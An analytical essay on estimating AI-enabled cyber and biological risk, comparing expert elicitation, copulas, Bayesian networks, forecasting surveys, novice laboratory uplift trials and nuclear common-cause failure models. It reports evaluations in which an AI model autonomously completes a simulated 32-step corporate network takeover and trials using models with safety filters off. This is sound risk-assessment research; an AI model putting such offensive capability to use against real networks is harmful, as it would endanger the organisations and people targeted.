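SaferAI's researchers distinguished the quality of the individual answers from the quality of the calculation that combines them, and defended the former. Experts had told them that narrow questions were easier to think about, and a standard textbook on expert elicitation cites several studies in which detailed questions gave better results than a single question about the total. They noted that these studies were old and might not apply to their models. They were also unsure whether better individual answers would lead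 to a better combined estimate.

Another reason SaferAI divided the risk into parts is that it wants its models to help people choose safeguards and design better tests, and a single total cannot show which factor produces the risk. SaferAI also found that experts agreed more easily on narrow questions.

Roger thought that easy agreement among experts was a bad reason to prefer a set of questions. If experts agree on every factor but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the model, and calculating the total with the organiser's model hides that disagreement. He thought experts who disagree about the total should disagree about at least one question they are asked.

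The researchers replied that people may disagree about a total because they are imagining different attacks. Narrow questions make it easier to get everyone to consider the same attack, so any remaining disagreement is about the numbers. But they conceded that the different interpretations might be useful, since averaging over them also averages over many assumptions about how attacks unfold. They had no good counterargument and had not tested the idea.

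The two sides mostly agreed about dependence. SaferAI's researchers called the independence of their parameters a limiting assumption and said the models' biggest drawback was probably that they were static. Roger thought correlations mattered less than whether a model included every consideration that could greatly change the answer. Besides the two feedbacks, he listed drastic intervention by governments or companies, entirely new kinds of attack, and defenders using AI to find flaws in their own software. He supported collecting data on narrow questions but wanted people to weigh it in a broader judgement instead of feeding it into a fixed formula.

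Roger's objection is strongest where feedback is strong, as it probably is in cybercrime. But an expert who estimates a total may also forget the feedback, and nobody can check whether they did. SaferAI's researchers hope to ask for both kinds of estimate and use the totals to find out where their models are unrealistic. They had not yet done this because of the time and money required, and they had not compared their models with data on real incidents.

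### Joining the factors with copulas

SaferAI's researchers said that they could have represented dependence with copulas. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into one with a chosen pattern of dependence. Sklar's theorem guarantees that any joint distribution F can be written this way:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

F₁ to Fₙ are the distributions of the individual factors, and C is the copula. An analyst can therefore keep the experts' ranges and add the links between factors afterwards. With the common Gaussian copula, the computer draws correlated values from normal distributions, converts each to a percentile, and takes the value at that percentile of the factor's own distribution. If the correlation is strong and positive, a crew count near the top of its range will usually come with a similarly high success rate.

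The researchers left copulas out because experts would have to estimate more parameters, and they doubted that a badly estimated copula would be an improvement. Ten quantities form 45 pairs, so estimating their correlations at five capability levels would add 225 numbers to the 50 that each expert already estimates. The correlations must also be compatible with each other. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62.

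However, the four main factors form only six pairs, so estimating their correlations is a much smaller task. Leaving out the copula still amounts to estimating that every correlation is zero, and even a rough guess could be closer to the truth.

The type of copula also matters, particularly for catastrophes. In a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5, when one factor is in the top 5% of its range, the other is also in its top 5% about 24% of the time. This figure falls to 13% for the top 1% and 5% for the top 0.1%. In a t-copula, another common type, it can level off at about 25%. Two analysts could therefore agree on every factor and correlation but disagree about how often several factors reach extreme values together.

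*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) shows how a copula could work in an AI risk model. Its example is a made-up delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse, and delivers them. A Gaussian copula links these three stages, each of which has one distribution without AI and another with it. The AI versions usually perform better but have a small chance, about 2% in the forecasting stage, of drawing from a separate distribution meant to represent rare failures.

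Perrier also models the business as a Markov chain, in which each stage is in a state such as normal operation, minor failure or major failure, and the next state depends on the current one. The results, in arbitrary units of cost or time, are:

| | Mean | Level exceeded in the worst 5% of runs | Average of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula, no AI | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Copula, AI at all three stages | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
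| Markov chain, no AI | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Markov chain, AI at all three stages | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

In both models, AI makes the worst outcomes worse on average. But it lowers the mean in the copula model and raises it in the Markov model, and their results also differ at the 5% level. Whether AI looks like an improvement in a typical year therefore depends on the model, which is an example of structural uncertainty.

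Perrier concludes that the Markov results show how correlated AI failures can amplify risk. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correlation, because Perrier had already given the AI stages their rare failures, and neither table includes a run with the same AI stages but no links between them.

Perrier suggests filling gaps in the data on AI by borrowing distributions from similar technologies, such as older warehouse robots, and adjusting them as evidence comes in. That could work for a single stage, but correlations between stages are harder to borrow because AI may change them. For example, an AI picking system might handle bad forecasts better than human workers do, which would weaken the link between forecasting and picking.

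### A network that can represent interactions

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes modelling AI risk with Bayesian networks. The paper, from the University of California, Berkeley, is mainly a guide to building these networks and uses phishing as its example. Each variable in a Bayesian network is a node, and arrows show which variables influence which others. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

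The earlier success rates for novices and experts (1% and 10% without AI, 2% and 20% with it) make up one of these tables. Each combination has its own number, so an analyst could change the novices' rate with AI to 3% without changing the other three. In a model that multiplies a skill factor by an AI factor, that change would also alter at least one other rate.

The network also allows reasoning from effects to causes. Suppose novices make 20,000 attempts with AI and succeed 400 times, while experts make 1,000 and succeed 200 times. Experts make about 5% of the attempts, but when an attack succeeds, the chance that an expert was behind it is one in three.

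SaferAI describes its models as Bayesian networks too, but each step's probability depends only on the previous step and a benchmark score. That is enough to calculate the chance of a successful attack but, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, not to answer other questions, such as how likely one step is given that another succeeded. Jackson and colleagues cite SaferAI's work as evidence that such networks are useful, but note that its success-or-failure nodes can miss partial successes and interaction effects.

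Tables with more causes or levels need more numbers. For example, a node with five three-level causes has 243 combinations to fill in. Jackson and colleagues therefore expect early work to focus on small or medium-sized networks for narrow questions. They argue that Bayesian networks can cope with scarce data, whereas Monte Carlo simulations typically need historical records. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because SaferAI's simulation runs on expert estimates. Someone also still has to supply the missing numbers in a Bayesian network, although the network shows clearly where they are needed.

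One suggestion is to treat an expert's estimate as if it were data, with more weight for more confident experts. If an expert puts a step's chance at 30% and the analyst gives that the weight of 20 cases, it counts as 6 successes out of 20. If 8 of the next 10 real attempts succeed, the estimate becomes

(6 + 8) / (20 + 10) ≈ 47%

The method lets evidence gradually replace opinion. But SaferAI found that some experts give narrow ranges even when their estimates are far from their colleagues', so an expert's confidence may be a poor guide to how much weight their estimate deserves.

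Jackson and colleagues accept that expert agreement alone is not enough to validate the finished network. They suggest further tests, including whether the network would have predicted new incidents from the information available beforehand. The entries for rare combinations will remain largely guesswork until there are enough incidents to run such tests.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

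For biological risks, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) took the more direct route that Roger prefers. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters how likely an epidemic caused by people, whether by accident or on purpose, was to kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also asked how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that likelihood.

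The median expert gave a baseline estimate of 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study also reports a scenario in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The safeguards in that scenario include measures to stop people from tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

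| | Without the added safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | Not asked |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 0.4% |

The safeguards lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points if AI has this capability. Without it, they could lower the risk by at most 0.3 points, because the baseline risk is only 0.3%. The capability and the safeguards therefore interact when effects are measured as differences. Whether they also interact when effects are measured as ratios depends on the missing number, which is the risk with the safeguards but without the capability. The safeguards cut the higher risk by 68%, so there would be no interaction on the ratio scale if they also cut the baseline by 68%, to about 0.1%.

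These forecasts are medians across a group, so subtracting or dividing them doesn't show how any one expert would answer. They also can't show why the experts expect the safeguards to work. However, an expert could allow for feedback and other routes to an epidemic even if no model includes them.

The baseline is an average over everything the expert thinks might happen, including the chance that AI reaches the capability in question, so it is not an estimate for a world without AI. If an expert puts the risk at 1.5% with the capability and 0.3% overall, those estimates imply at most a 20% chance of the capability, since 0.2 × 1.5% already equals 0.3%. Most participants did expect AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

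If the experts meant what they said, their baseline should then have moved towards 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a later survey of 77 people, begun after August 2025, about a similar outbreak in 2028. The median estimate was again 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the group had a different make-up and the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But the result suggests that people's answers to "what if" questions may not predict what they will believe when the condition comes true.

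The later survey also asked respondents to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices with AI completed a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 5% of novices without it. Their median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. In a purely multiplicative model where every outbreak depends on novices' skill, a fivefold increase in skill would have raised the risk fivefold, to 1.5%.

The answers fit better if only part of the risk depends on novices. Let f be that part. Then

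1 + f × (5 − 1) = 0.7 / 0.3

gives f = ⅓. With a tenfold increase in skill, the same formula predicts a risk of 1.2%. When the survey asked about a trial in which 50% succeeded, the median was 1.3%. This is only a rough reading of group medians, but it shows that direct forecasts can reveal something about structure if the questions vary one factor at a time.

The middle half of respondents' estimates of the baseline ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Some respondents answered again after learning that AI had given novices no detectable help in a 2025 trial. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of their forecasts of outbreak risk narrowed considerably. Parry and colleagues interpret the narrower range as greater consensus. But the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may have moved towards the group, which would narrow the range without making the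 estimate more accurate.

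## Why do experiments measure interactions so poorly?

An experiment could replace some of these forecasts with measurements, but each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations to test. The five conditions compared for the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches make 32 combinations, and the nine steps of the ransomware attack make 512. A study of five conditions with 153 participants would have fewer than five people per combination on average.

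Factorial experiments use participants more efficiently, because each person counts towards several comparisons. Suppose one coin toss decides whether a participant gets AI and a second decides whether they get laboratory training. The researcher can then use everyone to estimate both the effect of AI and the effect of training. The estimate of the interaction between the two also uses everyone, but it is much noisier.

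### How many people does an interaction take?

The statistician Andrew Gelman works out how much noisier in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). Suppose that N people are split evenly among the four groups and that their outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect of AI is its average effect over all participants. It is the difference between two averages, each taken over N/2 people, so its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

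√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the effect of AI on trained people minus its effect on untrained people. That takes four averages of N/4 people each, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

which is twice as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so an interaction as large as the main effect needs 4 times as many people. If the interaction is half as large, it needs 16 times as many. Interactions among three conditions are worse again. Their standard error is four times that of a main effect, so even one as large as the main effect needs 16 times the sample.

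An interaction is half as large as the main effect if, for example, AI raises success by 4.5 percentage points for untrained people and 7.5 points for trained people. The main effect is the average, 6 points, and the interaction is the difference, 3 points. If the two effects are instead 3 and 9 points, the interaction is 6 points, and the study needs only 4 times the sample. Commenters asked Gelman why anyone should expect interactions to be half the size of main effects. He called this assumption a useful starting point and agreed that the factor of 16 applies to one set of assumptions.

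Some interactions in AI risk could be much larger than that. If AI does nothing for untrained people and adds 12 points for trained people, the interaction is twice the main effect, and a study large enough to detect the main effect can also detect the interaction. A bottleneck, like the hardest step in the earlier four-step attack, can produce this pattern.

A study designed in the usual way, with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect, has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When such a study does find a statistically significant interaction, its estimate is on average more than three times too high, because only chance overestimates are large enough to reach significance.

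### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the trial that prompted some forecasters to lower their estimates of outbreak risk, shows what these numbers mean in practice. It tested whether AI helps beginners in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 people chosen at random had the internet and frontier AI models with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

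The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

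Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and about 150 people would have been enough to detect that difference. Experts and skilled forecasters also guessed too high, at 12% and 27%. With a true rate of 6.6%, a study needs about 630 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, using the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting an interaction half that size, such as AI adding 5 points for one group and 8 for another, would take about 10,000 people.

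The trial cost $1.9 million, according to one of its organisers (METR, 2026). At the same cost per person, a trial with 10,000 people would cost over $120 million. That estimate is probably too high, because some costs wouldn't grow with the number of participants. Still, few funders would pay even a fraction of it to estimate one interaction.

Ratios are especially hard to measure when success is rare. For four small groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio-scale interaction is roughly

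√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

where a, b, c and d are the numbers of successes in each group. With five successes in every group, the 95% interval extends by a factor of almost 6 in each direction. Narrowing that to a factor of 1.5 takes about 90 successes per group, or some 1,400 people per group if 6.6% of them succeed.

Hong and colleagues looked for interactions between AI and their participants' characteristics. Too few people completed the harder tasks, so they could do this only for cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. They found no sign that the benefit of AI depended on reasoning ability, experience in biology, earlier use of AI, or how often someone searched YouTube.

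That is very weak evidence that no such interactions exist. If the participants are divided into two equal groups, AI would have to help one group by about 43 percentage points more than the other for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the difference were half the 13.5-point gain seen in cell culture, the chance of detecting it would be about 7%, barely above the 5% rate of false alarms. The trial also cannot show whether AI helps experts more than novices, because all the participants were beginners.

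Recording partial progress gets more information from each participant. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after basic pipetting into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group than in the comparison group. The 21 results are not independent, because everyone who reaches a late step also counts at the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps gave an 81% to 96% chance, depending on the task, that AI helped people advance. So AI probably helped beginners get further, even though it made no clear difference to how many finished.

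The control group's results were also useful. The METR account notes that people had disagreed about what novices can do without AI, and that future trials now have a baseline.

### From single tasks to a whole workflow

When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose an attack had five such tasks and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by the same unknown amount:

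| | Per task | Five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low end | 0.74 | 0.2 |
| Estimate | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| High end | 2.62 | 123 |

This table is only an illustration. It assumes that one multiplier applies to every task, so any error in estimating it affects all of them. It also ignores that success rates cannot exceed 100%. Novices without AI already succeeded at cell culture 55% of the time, so no help could multiply that rate by more than 1.8. Still, an interval that looks fairly narrow for one task is compatible with anything from a fivefold reduction to a hundredfold increase over five tasks.

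Simple multiplication can mislead. Three tasks with a multiplier of 1.4 each would give 2.7, but the researchers' statistical model gives 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Two likely reasons are the ceiling and the fact that people who have succeeded at the earlier tasks tend to be more able, and would often have succeeded at the next one without AI. The model's estimate is higher than the raw ratio of 0.79 because it also uses results from the separate tasks, and the AI group did better at four of the five. With so few people finishing, the estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis.

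Hong and colleagues also removed some of the dependence between steps that a real project would have. They gave participants the DNA for the virus task, so a mistake in assembling DNA could not spoil the virus later. A real attacker would have to use whatever the previous step produced. The trial therefore captures dependence that comes from a person's skill but not from flawed materials.

It can be difficult to tell which step stops people, even within one task. In the DNA task, participants had to pick the right fragments from a set of 17 and a suitable way of joining them before doing the laboratory work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the trial counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to make the correct DNA, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But when Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the laboratory notebooks for *Why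 didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they found that many people had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones in their last attempt.

| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group who got this far | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right fragments | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
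| Made the correct DNA | 12 | 41% |

The hands-on work succeeded 12 times in 56 (21%) on the original count and 41% of the time on the new count. If perfect AI advice had brought all 60 people to the hands-on stage with the right plan, there would have been about one more success at the original rate and about 13 more at the new rate.

The estimate of 13 assumes that people who chose the wrong fragments would have done as well in the laboratory as those who chose the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether this is true. If the same people tend to struggle at both stages, the gain would be smaller.

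Choosing fragments is done on a computer, and AI seems to help much more with computer work than with work done by hand. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The effect of AI may depend on the type of task, but the gap between this result and the 1.4 from the laboratory study is not an estimate of that interaction, because the two studies had different participants and measured different outcomes.

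Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models often did better alone than with a novice, so results depend partly on how well people use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that participants may not realise that they can upload photographs of their experiments for advice. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded any, despite four hours of training in using AI. Letting people use several models, as Hong and colleagues did, may improve results because one model can be used to check another, but it makes the benefit of any single model harder to measure.

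### Should small studies aim for statistics at all?

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with only ten participants, five with ChatGPT o1 and five without. The participants, all beginners, were asked to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin over three days. Three people with AI and one without finished on the first attempt. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear about 26% of the time.

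The daily results show how quickly a chain uses up its participants:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Day 2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Day 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |

By the third day, the comparison group had one person left. An analyst needs the day 3 success rate among people who got through the first two days, which is where there is the least data. Longer chains of steps and harder early steps leave even less.

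Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the work into segments that everyone attempts, including people who failed the previous one. This keeps the number of participants high at every stage and still lets researchers check whether people who succeed at one segment tend to succeed at the next. But if the organisers supply fresh materials for each segment, as they did in the larger trial, the experiment no longer captures how flawed materials from one segment affect the next.

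They also argue that seeking statistical power makes no sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather collect detailed observations of how AI helps or hinders. For example, in early sessions a version of ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Observations like this can reveal a link that nobody had thought to include in a model, and the notebook study of the DNA task is a good example of their value. But these observations don't measure how strong the link is, and an analyst needs a number for that to multiply the factors.

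### Testing a whole attack at once

Another approach is to run the entire chain and record how often it succeeds. The result includes every interaction that the test reproduces, so nobody has to estimate them one by one. Murray and colleagues criticise standard benchmarks for measuring capabilities in isolation and missing the interactions between them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An AI model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. A month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10.

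If all 32 steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of success at each step is

0.3^(1/32) ≈ 96.3% for the earlier version and 0.6^(1/32) ≈ 98.4% for the later one.

A gain of about two percentage points per step would then double the success rate of the whole attack. But the overall success rates would be the same if 31 steps were certain to succeed and the chance of success at the remaining one rose from 30% to 60%. They would also be the same if success depended entirely on whether the model happened to start with a good plan.

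These explanations predict different results for an attack twice as long. If the steps are equally difficult and independent, the earlier version would finish it only 9% of the time. If success depends only on having a good plan, it would still finish about 30% of the time. The overall success rate includes the effects of interactions, but we can't tell from it which interactions are present.

The number of steps completed provides a little more information. If the steps were equally hard and each run ended at its first failure, the earlier version should have completed about 18 steps on average. It completed 22, which means its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps rather than the predicted 12. This suggests that the harder steps come later, though seven runs are too few to be sure. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones,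 so AISI could in principle look for the points where runs tend to stop.

Ten runs also leave the total very uncertain. The 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 runs, and 26% to 88% for 6. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would come out at least this far ahead about 18% of the time.

More runs would help, and they are easier to arrange than more volunteers. About 80 runs could distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one, and about 1,250 could reveal an interaction of 15 percentage points, half that difference. AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so 1,250 runs could use up to 125 billion. That is expensive, but a government or a large company could afford it. Tests of AI systems acting alone are therefore the best prospect for measuring interactions directly. AISI has already noticed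 that larger token budgets help recent models more than older ones, which is one such interaction.

Repeating the test on one network still shows only how the model performs on that network. AISI has one other network of this kind, called Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview never completed it, getting stuck in the ordinary office systems before it reached the industrial ones. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 runs. Two networks are not enough to estimate how success varies across the millions of networks that attackers might target.

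Both networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would have to gain. Nobody is watching for intruders, there are no defensive tools, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. On a defended network, one noisy action could ruin every later step. If each of the 32 steps had a 2% chance of triggering an alarm that ended the attack, a 60% success rate would fall to

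0.6 × 0.98³² ≈ 31%

A careful model and a reckless one could therefore get the same score in AISI's test but perform very differently in a real attack. AISI says it is developing networks with active monitoring and a live response to intrusions. Testing the same AI models with and without those defences would show how much the defences affect each one's performance. Researchers who model cyber risk currently have to guess at this interaction.

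### What larger samples cannot fix

Researchers cannot run the most dangerous steps. Hong and colleagues used a stand-in virus and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among their requirements and rule out any procedure in which a likely mistake could create a hazard. No study will ask volunteers to release a pathogen. If AI's help with the laboratory work also changes the odds of success at later steps such as release, researchers cannot measure that effect in safe experiments, however many people take part.

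Researchers also can't recruit the most skilled attackers, such as teams that work for governments, so someone has to extrapolate from other people. The result depends on the choice of scale. If AI raises novices' success from 1% to 2%, as in the earlier example, experts who succeed 10% of the time without it would reach 20% if the ratio carries over, but 11% if the difference does. The harm that AI adds through experts is ten times as large in the first case, and even a perfect measurement of the novices would not settle which case is right.

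Studies with ordinary experts, such as professional biologists, would narrow the gap, but experts are harder to recruit than novices. The METR account adds that success is hard to define when the task is original research rather than an established procedure, and that research with dangerous uses needs more oversight. It recommends starting to pilot such studies now.

Volunteers also behave differently from attackers. Participants in the laboratory trial worked in four-hour sessions for eight weeks and were not allowed to study at home. A determined group could spend years on the problem, learn to use AI well, and build its own tools around it. For these reasons, the METR account suggests trials may understate what AI can do in the real world, though it says researchers don't yet know whether they do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

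AI models also change while a trial is running. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year, during which AI companies released four new frontier models. The AI group got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, so it had different models available in the last weeks than in the first. The results came out about six months after the final session. According to the METR account, a company usually has between a few days and a few weeks from the end of a model's training to its planned release. The account proposes running large trials every six months to check whether quicker tests are still a good guide.

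*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run such studies and describes ways to make them faster and easier to compare, including shared task collections and testing systems that track versions. Researchers could then repeat a trial with a newer model without redesigning the whole trial.

Researchers would still have to measure the interactions again each time the models change. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the DNA task. In 2025, manual skill did little to help someone whose AI had recommended the wrong fragments. With a model that recommends the right ones, the same skill would make much more difference, so any estimate from that trial of how skill and AI interact would already be out of date.

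## Can records of past failures and incidents supply the missing numbers?

Real accidents and attacks happen under conditions that no researcher could safely set up, so records of them might fill the gaps that experiments leave. Nuclear engineers have used such records for half a century to estimate how often pieces of safety equipment fail together, which is the kind of estimate AI risk models lack.

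### The beta-factor model

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, so plants keep backup pumps. Suppose a plant has two, and each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million attempts. But one technician may have serviced both incorrectly, or both may contain the same faulty part.

The beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the mid-1970s, divides each pump's failures into two groups. A share β comes from causes that disable both pumps at once, and the rest are independent. If each pump fails with probability q, then

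P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With β = 10%, this gives 0.0001 + 0.0000008, or about 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the figure for independent pumps. Nearly all of the total comes from the first term, so eliminating every independent failure would lower it by less than 1%.

The model treats every common cause as disabling all the pumps, which is too simple for groups of three or more. Engineers often use the alpha-factor model for these, which counts how many components fail at once:

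αₖ = events that disable exactly k components / all failure events

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that, in American plants, about 1.07% of events in which motor-driven pumps fail to start disable two pumps at once. Each of those events counts as two pump failures, so β for a pair is about 2%. Two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 attempts would then fail together about once in 45,000, still 22 times as often as if their failures were independent.

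### The Reactor Safety Study

Nobody had estimates like these in 1975. That October, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400. Its engineers mapped the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core and estimated their total probability at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

For some combinations of failures, the engineers assumed only that the joint probability lay between the product of the two separate probabilities and the smaller of them, and took the geometric mean of those limits. For the two pumps, the limits are 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, and the geometric mean is about 1 in 32,000. That happens to be close to the 1 in 45,000 from the later pump data, but the engineers had little data to check it against.

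The NRC presented the results with great confidence, claiming in its press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. After Congressman Morris Udall wrote to express misgivings, the NRC set up a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis.

According to the NRC's policy statement on the Lewis review (1979), the review group praised the study's general method and called the work a substantial advance. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that their error bounds were "greatly understated". It blamed thin data, questionable statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures.

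The beta-factor model shows why an unknown link between failures widens the range of estimates. If β could be anything from 1% to 30%, the chance that both pumps fail is between about 1 in 91,000 and 1 in 3,300. The upper figure is 27 times the lower one, even though the analyst knows exactly how often each pump fails.

The NRC accepted the criticism in a January 1979 policy statement. It withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and stopped treating the overall risk estimate as reliable. But it let its staff keep using parts of the study where the data was good enough, and it supported wider use of the method. In a reply to a letter from that month, the NRC wrote that it had not withdrawn its support for WASH-1400. A staff survey attached to the policy statement had found only three past uses of the study that needed review.

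Ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. Its account of how accidents could happen was therefore useful, even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable.

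The accident was also evidence about the total meltdown rate. American power reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was 2.5%. At 1 in 2,000, it was 22%. A meltdown was therefore about nine times as likely at the higher rate, though the accident could still have been bad luck. A single accident can't show whether an estimate is wrong because of the failure rates, the links between them or a missing scenario.

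### Pooling failures across reactors

No single plant has enough joint failures to estimate β, so the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory combine the records of all American plants. Ma and colleagues, who work at the two organisations and the University of California, Los Angeles, give these totals:

| Period | Common-cause events | Events per year | Events that completely disabled the whole group |
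|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

Fewer failures are good for safety but make the risk harder to estimate. With 25 complete failures, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 16 to 37, so the top is about twice the bottom. With two failures, it runs from 0.2 to 7, so the top is about 30 times the bottom. Ma and colleagues think the estimates may need a new method as data becomes scarce.

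Pooling also assumes that the combined cases are alike. The standard estimates started from one shared distribution for all equipment, which analysts then updated with data on each type. When researchers made separate starting estimates, the figures for pumps and generators fell by about 40% to 70%. The figures for strainers, which keep debris out of cooling water, were two to three times higher than the shared ones. The choice of starting estimate mattered less where data was plentiful.

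How often a failure disables more than one component also depends on its cause. For motor-driven pumps, 3.5% of failures with environmental causes disable two pumps, compared with 1.07% of all failures. To reuse a β for AI safeguards, an analyst would have to decide whether a safety filter is more like a pump or a strainer, and there is no good way to decide.

Software would be a closer match, but nuclear engineers don't have settled numbers for it either. In fiscal year 2024, the NRC asked the Idaho laboratory to explore whether operating records could supply those numbers for digital control systems. Ma and colleagues distinguish the failure of redundant programs that do the same job from the failure of one digital system that several others rely on. They want analysts to model the second kind of failure explicitly instead of representing it by a ratio such as β. OpenAI's internal software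 store was such a shared system, since agents reached both the internet and each other through it.

### Fukushima

Even a long record of ordinary failures is little help in estimating the risk from a cause that no plant has yet experienced. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had six reactors and 13 emergency diesel generators when an earthquake cut off its outside power on 11 March 2011. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded generators, electrical panels and the seawater pumps that cooled some of the generators. The tsunami was more than twice as high as the designers had allowed for. Only one generator kept working, and three reactors melted down.

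Suppose an analyst had given each of 12 generators a 1% chance of failing in an emergency. If the failures were independent, the chance of all 12 failing together would be 1 in 10²⁴. With a β of 10%, it would be about 1 in 1,000, however many generators there were. Neither number applies to an emergency in which a large tsunami hits the plant. The earthquake created the need for the generators and also caused the tsunami that disabled nearly all of them. The analyst needed the chance of failure in that particular emergency, which an average over ordinary tests and breakdowns can't provide.

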